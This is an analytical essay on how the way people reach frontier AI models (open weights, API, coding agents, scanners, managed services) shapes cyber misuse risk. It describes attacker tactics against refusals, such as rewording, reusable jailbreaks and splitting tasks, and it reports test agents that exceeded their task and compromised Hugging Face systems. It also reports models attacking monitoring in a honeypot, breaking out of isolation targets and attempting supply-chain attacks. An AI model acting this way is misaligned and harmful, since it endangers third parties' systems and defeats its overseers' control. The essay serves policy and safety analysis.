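# Cyber misuse of frontier AI models: direct access compared with access through tools and platforms

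## Ways of reaching a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families, which take in text and produce text. People use them to write software, search documents and answer questions, and some use or try to use them to break into computers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.

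How much help someone gets from a frontier model when trying to misuse it for cyberattacks depends partly on how they reach it. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model (the trained network and its parameters) from the system (the model plus the interface, data connections and safety filters around it). One model can be used in many systems, and the risks differ between them.

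The most important parts of the machinery around a model are the API and the harness. An API, or application programming interface, lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the arrangement when Claude was opened to developers in 2023 as "tokens in, tokens out" (tokens are fragments of words). The developer's program sent a prompt, the model returned a completion, and the program decided what happened next. A harness is software that runs this exchange in a loop. It asks the model what to do, runs the tool the model picks, and feeds the result back so the model can choose the next step. This lets the model run a command, read the error message and try another, rather than just describe the command.

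A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. If a file-sharing program does not check who is asking for a file, that omission is a vulnerability, and a script that uses it to copy everybody's files is an exploit. A flaw is a zero-day if nobody who could fix the program knows about it, so users have no patch to install.

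Work on such flaws is dual use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often has to try an exploit to prove that the flaw is real. Defenders analyse malware and validate exploits every day. Anthropic's safety filters may interrupt this work, although all users can look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals who want fewer such interruptions.

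### From most control to least

An open-weight model gives its user the most control, because anyone can download its parameters, run it on hardware of their choosing with no company in between, and alter it. This is why *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) calls AI dual use on two levels: people can use a system as it stands for good or bad ends, and they can also rework a system that its makers meant only for good ones. Reworking a model can be cheap, which is one reason attackers might turn to open-weight models. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The main obstacle is hardware. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to run large and powerful models, so being able to download one is less useful to someone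 who can't buy or rent the computers to run it.

With a closed model, the provider keeps the parameters on its own servers, and the bare API gives an ordinary customer the most control available. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* calls this "Direct model prompting access". The customer writes every instruction, including the standing ones that come before a conversation starts, receives what the model generates, and builds the harness. Although this use is direct, Hurel and colleagues would class it as black-box access, because the customer can send queries and observe outputs but cannot see the weights, architecture and training data that white-box access would reveal. The provider can also refuse a request, limit the rate of requests or close the account, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

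The next route is the provider's own chat app or coding agent. The provider writes the standing instructions and decides which tools the model has, and the user types the rest. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic launched in 2025, comes with a ready-made harness. The user gives up some control but saves a lot of work. The routes are therefore not listed in order of power, since a person who could not build a decent harness may get more done with a ready-made agent than with the bare API. Some products, such as Claude Managed Agents, fall between these two routes. The customer chooses the model, writes the instructions and picks the tools, while Anthropic runs the loop and keeps a record of each session until the customer deletes it.

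The other routes go through an intermediary, a company that builds something on the provider's model and serves its own customers. Anthropic has had to define these routes carefully because it decides which intermediaries may sell security work done with its less restricted models. So far it takes applications only for managed services, but the definitions are useful outside that program too.

Anthropic calls a customer-facing product unconstrained if it does not meet the test for a constrained one. Customers of unconstrained products can typically give the model their own instructions or see its responses as written. Examples include general chatbots that third parties have built on Claude and many coding tools.

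Anthropic defines a constrained product as one whose customers can neither steer the model nor see its raw output. A vulnerability scanner can qualify even though its customers start it and adjust its settings. A product that allows either kind of access is unconstrained. Developers can prevent both through product design. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a general guide for people who build applications, suggests replacing free-text input with a list of approved choices where possible, and returning material from a checked collection instead of newly generated text.

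A managed service gives the customer the least control over the model. The intermediary's own staff use the model to do security work on code and systems that the customer owns or operates. The customer gets a finished product, such as a report of findings or a repaired piece of code, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The staff still have all the control that the bare API offers, so the safety of the arrangement depends on them.

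### Three tests of direct access

Those six routes overlap, so a product's name isn't enough to classify access as direct or mediated. The classification depends mostly on who writes the model's instructions, who sees its output unaltered, and who chooses the target and acts on the result. Access is direct when the user does all three, and mediated when a tool, a platform or a human operator actually limits what the user can ask, see or do.

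Each question concerns something different that an attacker would want. Someone who writes the instructions can rephrase a request that failed. Someone who reads the raw output can learn from a partial answer and ask a better question next. Anthropic's two product categories are based only on the first two questions, but the third matters a great deal in security, because a finding that lets people repair their own server can be the first step in a crime when the server belongs to somebody else.

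| Route | Who writes the instructions | Who sees the raw output | Who chooses the target and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | User | User | User |
| Bare API | User | User | User |
| Provider's chat app or coding agent | User, after the provider's standing instructions | User | User |
| Unconstrained product | Usually the user, after the intermediary's standing instructions | Usually the user | Usually the user |
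| Constrained product | Intermediary | Intermediary's software | User may choose the target, and acts on a processed result |
| Managed service | Intermediary's staff | Intermediary's staff | Staff work on the customer's own systems; the customer acts on a finished report |

The fourth row includes the word "usually" because unconstrained products don't always give users direct access. Anthropic's unconstrained category covers whatever doesn't fit its other categories, so it would include a tool that runs only its maker's prompts but shows the model's answers unedited. That tool's users would fail the first test for direct access.

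The fifth row also has a weakness. A scanner may hide the model completely and still let the customer enter the address of the system to scan. Unless the intermediary checks who owns that system, the customer still controls whether the scan is an audit or an attack. Anthropic's definition of a managed service limits the work to what the customer owns or operates, but its definition of a constrained product has no such limit.

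### What the provider knows is a separate matter

None of the three tests covers whether the provider has any idea who the user is. How well the provider can see a user varies separately from how close that user gets to the model.

A security firm that has joined Anthropic's verification program and works through the API writes its own instructions, reads the raw answers and meets fewer automatic blocks than other customers do. In return for this control, Anthropic knows about as much about the firm as it can about any customer. To join, the firm had to supply details of the organisation and the applicant, describe its security work, and attest to the security controls that its level of access requires. If it reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, it also had to prove that it controls the cloud account. Anthropic normally requires data retention from members so that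 it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw the access granted under the program.

Duck.ai, a chat service from DuckDuckGo, lets people talk to leading models without creating an account, according to TechRadar's *Duck.ai by DuckDuckGo review*. DuckDuckGo is best known for a search engine that does not track its users. According to its page *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the company removes IP addresses and other personal metadata before passing a prompt on, so requests to Anthropic or OpenAI appear to come from DuckDuckGo. Both providers have agreed to delete prompts and responses after generating a reply, though a chat may stay in short-term memory for up to an hour, and Anthropic may keep chats where the law requires it or where needed to combat malicious use. The free service includes Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Subscribers to the top plan get Claude Opus 5.5,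 which Anthropic calls its most capable cyber model yet, and GPT-6.2 Sol.

Duck.ai users can type prompts and read replies, which gives them roughly the same control as the provider's own chat app. This is less than the bare API offers a programmer who wants to attach a harness. The provider still processes each prompt and can refuse to answer. The main thing it loses is the ability to tell who is asking and whether it has refused that person before. This loss follows from the privacy that Duck.ai promises its users, and nothing here suggests that attackers favour the service.

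A provider can sometimes tell users apart without knowing who they are, which places these users between the named firm and the anonymous visitor. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that application builders attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, which the builder makes by scrambling a username or email address. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the codes let the company block one offending user where it might otherwise have to cut off the builder's whole organisation. The page links the blocking of individuals to suspicious biological and chemical activity, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI treats suspected hackers. Companies that relay requests to several providers can also pass the codes along, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

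Open-weight models give the user complete control and the developer no view of how they are used. A developer can require people to register before downloading a model, but registration does not show what they do with it afterwards. Even a company that hosts such a model for others can set up its service so that it cannot see users' prompts or the model's replies. Duck.ai, for example, sends some requests to Tinfoil, which runs open-weight models inside sealed hardware so that its own staff cannot read them.

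Shah and colleagues propose restricting dangerous capabilities to "vetted user groups and use cases", which combines two measures. Vetting tells the provider who the users are, and restricting use cases limits their control over the model. A provider can do either without the other, and treating them as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion about what platforms add to safety.

### Two hard cases

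Coding agents often run inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands the model runs. It can stop those commands from reaching certain files or parts of the internet. The sandbox appears to be a tool limiting what the user can do, which would make the access mediated.

Whether a sandboxed coding agent gives direct access to a model depends on who controls the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in Claude Code is off by default, and the person who turns it on also decides what it permits. Some of the agent's tools run outside the sandbox even when it is on. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, but a user can choose a mode that removes the file and network boundaries altogether. In both products, the sandbox protects users from the agent's mistakes but does little to stop them from using the agent to harm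 others. Because users can remove the limits whenever they like, their access is direct.

An employer can enforce Claude Code's sandbox for every developer on its staff, which restricts what the agent can do. But each developer still writes the instructions, reads the code that comes back, and could run it on another machine. An enforced sandbox therefore limits the agent more than the developer, and it is safer to count the access as direct unless the employer also controls those other machines.

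The other hard case is the thin app, which passes whatever the user types to the model and shows the reply. For contracts and billing, the app is an intermediary between the provider and the user, but in practice the user passes all three tests, so the access is direct. Duck.ai is such an app, regardless of how much it alters the metadata.

Most apps, though, add their own limits to the model, and these may not hold. Shevlane describes an early method for narrowing what OpenAI's GPT-3 would do. The builder of a mathematics chatbot would place each user's question into a template after a few worked examples, one of which showed the bot declining a question about politics. The builder hoped the model would follow the pattern. Users of that bot still typed free text and read the model's own words, so by Anthropic's current definitions it would be an unconstrained product, and its limits would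 last only until someone persuaded the model to abandon them. OpenAI now tells builders to test whether users can redirect a feature by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. An instruction to the model is a weaker limit than a form with no free-text field, so an app that relies on instructions alone is closer to direct access than its maker may suppose.

OpenAI was more worried about thin apps in the GPT-3 period than its current practice suggests it is now. Shevlane reports that it wanted to keep outside developers from building any open-ended chatbots on GPT-3. Duck.ai now offers several newer OpenAI models as open-ended chatbots.

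### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a developer could control how people access a model, as well as whether they get it, goes back to Shevlane's chapter. Debate at the time was mostly about which models and code to publish. Shevlane objected that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who releases the information loses control of the tool, and withholding part of the information helps little, because users then know either too little to use the system at all or enough to use it for anything. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can instead allow some uses and not others. Shevlane called this structured access. It requires controls on who may do what with the model, and for which purpose, as well as controls that stop people from modifying or copying the model to escape those limits.

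Solaiman then laid out the options as a gradient of six levels, from fully closed through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open. At the end of 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, attached risks to a similar scale. Brammer's study for the institute drew on interviews, a survey and closed-door meetings with developers and researchers. It rated six kinds of risk at seven levels of access, and for malicious use the rating never fell as access widened:

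| Level of access | Risk of malicious use |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Low |
| Published paper only | Low |
| API for queries | Low to medium |
| API with some view of the model's components | Medium |
| Download after registration | Medium to high |
| Download without registration | Medium to high |
| Fully open | High |

These ratings are the group's considered opinion. Brammer says the group relied on its collective judgment where research was lacking, and calls the gradient "necessarily reductive". The ratings need further caution when applied to cyberattacks. The study left the balance between cyber offence and defence to a separate project. It also compared levels of access as if all else were equal, whereas a real attacker may be choosing between a weaker downloadable model and a stronger one behind an API. Its scale has no step for products that other companies build on a model, so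 it does not show whether a scanner or a managed service is safer than the underlying API.

All three works also predate today's models. In 2023, Brammer worried that people with API access might use creative prompting to get forbidden text, such as instructions for making a bomb. Claude Code came out two years later, and a rating of "low to medium" for a system that answers questions is weak evidence about one that runs commands for hours.

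Later work pays more attention to the user. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue that the risks of an AI system depend on the access it affords "and to whom", and that decision-makers still poorly understand the effects of different styles of access. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add that even when a model is available, who can use it in practice also depends on computing resources, technical skill and how useful the model is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the most pointed criticism, describing earlier schemes, including Shevlane's and Solaiman's, as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface. This is slightly unfair to Shevlane, who did describe a layer of outside applications between the model and the end user, but it is a fair description of the later scales, which leave out the intermediary.

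## Why a malicious user with direct access is ranked as the greatest risk

Since the access scales of the early 2020s leave out intermediaries, anyone who believes that a malicious person is more dangerous with the bare model than with a product built on it has to argue for it. The argument covers hosted models, which a provider runs on its own servers, and it has five premises:

1. A frontier model can do work that many attackers lack the skill or the time to do themselves.
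2. A direct user chooses the purpose of the work and the system to attack.
3. A direct user can rephrase a refused request, try it again, or split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless.
4. A direct user can attach a harness of their own.
5. A direct user sees everything the model produces.

Constrained products and managed services remove most of the freedoms in the last four premises, so among hosted routes, direct access leaves a malicious user the fewest obstacles. This argument ranks the routes but does not establish how much more dangerous direct access is or how many attackers use it.

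### Who holds the view

Companies tend to express this view through their decisions about access. The clearest case is Anthropic's program for security professionals, which is less willing to approve products that give their customers more control. The program considers managed services, and it now also considers constrained products built on the less restricted models, but only at the lowest of its three tiers, for defensive work, and with data retention on. It does not yet take applications for unconstrained products.

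Anthropic gives direct access to people it has checked, so its caution is about direct access for strangers. An approved organisation can have up to 75 users doing offensive work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic was similarly cautious with Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. SC Media reported that only about 200 organisations could use Mythos at first, and that the public version, Claude Fable, came with safety layers that block cybersecurity tasks or pass them to a weaker model.

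OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, names two pathways to severe cyber harm. A malicious person could use the model, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI plans for both and does not rank one above the other.

Most AI companies set their safety thresholds by what a model can do, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The thresholds are whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Neither depends on how the user reaches the model.

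The ranking is a reasonable inference, but the industry has not agreed on it. Testing it would require the same attackers to try the same model through different access routes, whereas the main published tests compare one model with another.

### Current models can do the work

The evidence for the first premise has become much stronger during 2026. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that it first published in 2023. A model at the High level for cybersecurity removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

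- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

A hardened target is one whose owners have fixed the known weaknesses and added further defences. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution because it could not rule that level out. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards.

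Part of the evidence came from tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and supervised by the company's own security experts. The experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Astra also had ordinary research tools and web access, and was told to find unknown flaws and exploit them. The experts checked the results and watched for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

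Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours of starting on the kernel, Astra could turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine. An attacker would need some access to the computer before using the kernel exploit, whereas the browser attack could begin with a victim opening a file.

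OpenAI also brought in Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Its FrontierCyber suite uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a goal, with no flaw planted for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest tier.

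| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular also tests longer operations, in which a model has to plan several stages and recover from its mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in February, solved none of these scenarios. Astra solved nine out of ten at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Irregular estimated that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

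Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but a newer result casts doubt on that limit. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's builders had reviewed its design for security and had planted no route to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

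Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". According to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

These results are consistent with Irregular's, because a well-designed network has many places to look for a mistake, while a fully hardened product may have very few. But these results and the browser and kernel tests together suggest that models can now compromise some hardened targets.

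Anthropic's models have also improved. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card.

This evidence shows what the models can do, but an ordinary customer doesn't get all of that capability. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its tests. The benchmark results in OpenAI's September 1 announcement reflect Daybreak Blue, a form of access for verified defenders, not the standard product. A malicious user who signs up for the API still has to get past the safeguards to use the capabilities described in the first premise.

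### From test scores to damage

A high test score also doesn't mean that an attacker could use the model to commit a crime successfully. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises researchers who treat a completed benchmark task as direct evidence of risk. Models were far weaker then, but the criticism still applies to some scores.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given but succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI then built a version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On that version, Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

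Models have made little progress at avoiding detection, which is a better reason for doubt. On Irregular's challenges that involve getting past monitoring and defences, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 53% on a subset of Irregular's challenges in February. Models became much better at finding and exploiting flaws over the same months. The lack of progress in evasion matters more for an intruder who needs to stay in a network for weeks than for one who can do the damage in an afternoon.

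Some sceptics, according to the research institute Epoch AI, argue that GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about Astra, which is two releases later. The lack of a catastrophe could equally be explained by safeguards that worked or attackers who were slow to adapt.

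It is also unclear which attackers gain most. The Frontier Model Forum notes that company thresholds focus on people with little skill and generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. In the browser and kernel tests, Astra worked without expert guidance, so a novice could in principle skip years of training, but would still have to recognise a worthwhile target and know what to do after breaking in. Astra also finished within days, which would save time for a team that already has the training.

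### OpenAI's threat model

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where a safeguard could stop them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the basis of the company's current threat model. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that frontier cyber risk is best judged by "operations or campaigns, rather than discrete actions". Each incident had required skill at discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection.

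For Astra, OpenAI considers three catastrophic scenarios:

- an exploit for a widely deployed system that can spread by itself from machine to machine
- disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- a major intrusion into international financial systems, with losses in the billions of dollars

In each case the company asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs to find flaws, build reliable exploits, link the steps together and keep the intrusion going. It considers both small groups and well-funded ones.

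The link between capability and catastrophe is easiest to see in the self-spreading exploit. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines how AI might help people build destructive worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. It identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no action from the victim and give the attacker extensive control. Astra has improved most at finding exploits. The paper also notes that there are few published models of how AI cyber capabilities would lead to harm, so OpenAI's scenarios rest more on judgment than on established estimates.

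OpenAI warns that an attacker can build a harmful operation out of steps that would each be allowed, spreading them over several sessions, accounts or products. A provider that checks answers one at a time, instead of judging the whole operation, may approve every step of an attack.

The threat model also leaves out what OpenAI calls conventional cyber abuse, such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware, which OpenAI separates from these large campaigns. A fraudster who needs a convincing email gains little from a custom harness and might do just as well with an ordinary writing tool. The case for ranking direct access highest is strongest for complex attacks, where the attacker has many decisions to make.

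### Purpose and target

OpenAI's taxonomy for cyber requests separates high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploitation of a hardened system, from harmful actions, which enable unauthorised or destructive acts on somebody else's systems. The same exploit could fall into either category depending on who owns the server and whether they agreed to the test. A direct user knows both facts, but the provider often has only the user's word for them. In a managed service, the staff who run the model can check them.

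Defenders object that they need the same freedom, and OpenAI's figures support them. Under standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove a flaw was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For exercises in which defenders imitate an attacker, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

Despite this objection, direct users do still choose the target, which is useful to honest and dishonest users alike. But the objection weakens the inference from "direct access is the most dangerous route for a malicious user" to "providers should restrict direct access". The ranking is only about malicious users, and a provider cannot tell whether a user is malicious from a request that a defender might also send.

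### Rephrasing, retrying and splitting

When a model refuses a request, a user who writes the instructions can reword it, claim another purpose, or try a different approach later. A user of a constrained product who can only press the same button again has none of these options. OpenAI includes repeated attempts, reusable jailbreaks and fragmented workflows in its threat model because users can adapt to refusals, and it tests its models against automated attackers that read each answer and adjust their strategy.

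Control over the instructions also helps an attacker once the model complies. OpenAI observes that people who use agents to look for vulnerabilities normally stay involved. They point the agent at a part of the system they know, ask it to develop their ideas and steer it away from dead ends. A skilled attacker with direct access could do the same.

The browser and kernel tests complicate the point, because Astra succeeded without any such help. If models can do more of the research alone, users would gain less from steering them than before, and choosing the target would be the freedom that matters most. A narrow product that only lets its user name a target could then become more dangerous than it looks.

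To split a task, an attacker must understand the whole well enough to divide it and reassemble the parts, which takes some of the skill that the model was supposed to replace. Splitting also doesn't require direct access. Someone could spread the parts across several products, and an intermediary that hides its users from the provider might make the pattern harder to spot. Direct access makes splitting easier mainly because the user can phrase each part freely.

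### The harness

A user who supplies the harness decides which tools the model has, how long it works and what happens when it stops. In Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and Irregular resumed the run. An attacker could resume runs automatically, whereas the customer of a finished product has to accept whatever limit its maker has set.

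One objection to this ranking is that the harness, the software around the model, may matter as much as the model, in which case access to a good harness could be the greater danger. The same tests provide some evidence for this. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking in its own harness. The older model scored higher both on simulated network attacks (100% compared with 86%) and on finding and exploiting flaws (80% compared with 72%). Because both the model and the harness changed, it is impossible to tell from these scores how much each contributed. OpenAI also treats its capability results as a lower bound, partly because a different harness might bring out more.

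Better models still make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt. It seems unlikely that a better harness alone would have produced that improvement.

An attacker also doesn't need to build anything special. In its browser and kernel tests, OpenAI used the standard Codex harness with up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task). Codex gives its users direct access, so they get a strong harness as well as control over the instructions. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to rank ready-made agents above the bare API than to rank direct access below the constrained routes. This could change if an intermediary sold a powerful attack harness behind a simple form, because its customers would have a great deal of capability despite having little control over the model.

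### Seeing the output

A user who reads the raw output can learn from partial answers and also keeps whatever the model produced. If the provider closes the account, the user still has any working exploit they have already copied. A user who receives only a list of flaws, or a repaired program, keeps less that would help in an attack.

Direct users don't see everything, so the premise is too strong as it stands. OpenAI says its external interfaces do not expose the model's full chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) or the company's internal safeguard policies. Its own testers can see both, which helps them work out why an attack on the safeguards failed. Outside testers who learned at which stage a safeguard had blocked them could also probe for weaknesses far more systematically than ordinary access would allow. An ordinary direct user therefore sees more than the customer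 of a constrained product but much less than a professional tester.

### Open-weight models leave fewer obstacles still

The argument applies only to hosted models because no provider can obstruct the misuse of a downloaded model. A stolen model would be similar. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that anyone who obtained a leading developer's model weights would have the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". If access were ranked only by how few obstacles a user faces, holding the weights would rank above every kind of hosted access.

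Some security writers conclude that the concern about hosted models is misplaced. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet technology and policy, describes stopping sophisticated users from misusing AI as impractical, since they can turn to open models that are already powerful enough for many purposes. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe wants policy to shift from denying attackers access to frontier models to helping defenders adopt AI faster. He accepts that attackers would then sometimes gain access to closed models too.

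The strength of this objection depends on the attacker's goal. If a downloadable model is good enough for the job, a hosted model adds no uplift, and it hardly matters how well the provider guards it. If the job needs the best model available, the attacker has to go through a provider or steal the weights. The difference between Sol and Astra suggests how much one generation can matter. Sol solved 34 FrontierCyber challenges but made no progress on Zero Energy. An open-weight model of about Sol's ability would be useful against ordinary targets but probably inadequate against well-defended ones.

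Direct access to a hosted model is therefore most worrying for the hardest attacks, and only while hosted models are more capable than open-weight ones. That gap shrinks whenever a developer releases the weights of a stronger model.

### Harm without a malicious user

In July 2026, AI agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no malicious user had told them to. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known software flaws into working exploits, and they went outside their task. Astra was not involved.

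OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a major one on August 28. Based on its later tests, the company believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

If so, the agents faced fewer obstacles inside OpenAI than they would have faced if a customer had been using them. They had the capability, the tools and instructions to develop exploits for a test. These account for much of the danger of direct access, and only a malicious purpose was missing.

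OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a "honeypot", a test that gives the model a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliable behaviour in other settings, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, shows that the honeypot covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

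Astra would also be harder to contain if it misbehaved. In another test, OpenAI gave models 22 targets based on the kinds of software it uses to run and isolate code. Astra broke through 10 and Sol one. Anthropic has also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

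A malicious user with direct access may well be the most dangerous kind of user for a hosted model, but that does not make misuse a greater risk than a model acting outside its instructions, as in the Hugging Face incident. One incident is not enough evidence to rank the two risks, which require partly different controls. For example, identity checks on customers would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test.

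## What tools and platforms take from an attacker, and what they hide from the provider

Suppose someone wants to break into a server at a company they have no connection with. They need a flaw in the server's software and a working exploit for it. They could look for help in five places: the bare API, a coding agent, a third party's chatbot, a code scanner, or a security firm that uses a model for its clients.

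| Route | What the stranger can ask | What comes back | What the provider can see | Whom the provider can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API | Anything, in any wording | The model's answer as written, or a refusal | Requests, answers and the account behind them | The stranger's account |
| Coding agent | Anything, in any wording | Code and the results of running it, or a refusal | The session and the account behind it | The stranger's account |
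| Third-party chatbot | Whatever the app lets a user type | Text, usually as the model wrote it | The same text, under the app maker's account | The app maker, or one user if the app maker labels its users |
| Code scanner | A check of some code | A list of flaws with evidence, and proposed repairs | The code and the scanner's instructions | The customer if the provider runs the scanner, otherwise usually the scanner's maker |
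| Managed service | A security test, agreed with the firm's staff | A finished report | The staff's work, under the firm's account | The firm |

Moving down the table, the stranger loses control over the model, but the provider also loses sight of the stranger.

### The API and the coding agent

Through the bare API, the stranger can write anything, including a false claim to own the server. The provider sees the request and the answer, though it may have agreed not to store them. It also sees whatever the stranger's harness sends back to the model, such as the output of a command. It does not see what happens to an exploit after the stranger copies it.

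OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated safeguards that monitor API traffic to its most capable cyber models and can temporarily limit access when they detect enough suspicious activity. When an attacker uses the API directly, the account that loses access is the attacker's own, unless the credentials were stolen. For the provider, this is the main advantage of direct access.

A coding agent accepts the same requests and supplies the harness, but it may not have network access. OpenAI explained in February 2026 that the cloud version of Codex works in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers, with network access off by default. With that setting, the agent could study a copy of the target server's software and write an exploit, but it could not reach the server. The stranger would have to run the exploit elsewhere, and the agent could not learn from the server's responses. This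 would hinder a novice more than an experienced intruder.

The stranger can remove this obstacle, however. OpenAI launched the cloud version with no network access, but users asked for a choice, partly because an agent often needs to download software that a project depends on. Users can now open the network for each project, either to a list of approved sites or to the whole internet.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a second layer of control, a policy that determines when Codex must ask the user before it acts. When the user is the attacker, the attacker can approve those actions.

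A sandbox that an intermediary controls is harder to get around. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cyber actions to compare each proposed action with the approved scope before it runs, enforce separate file and network boundaries, and stop the work if no reviewer is available. If an intermediary did all this on its own machines, an attacker could not switch these measures off. But OpenAI treats them as separate from its own API safeguards, so they exist only if the intermediary builds them.

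### What the user of a real scanner can change

A tool built for a fixed task can greatly limit what an attacker can do with the model. One example is Codex Security, which OpenAI offers as a research preview to some paying ChatGPT customers. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the user connects a GitHub repository (a store of a project's code), and the scanner first builds a threat model of the project, describing where an attacker could enter, what data is sensitive and which parts of the code matter most. It then looks for flaws, tries to reproduce each one in an isolated environment, and proposes a patch for a person to review.

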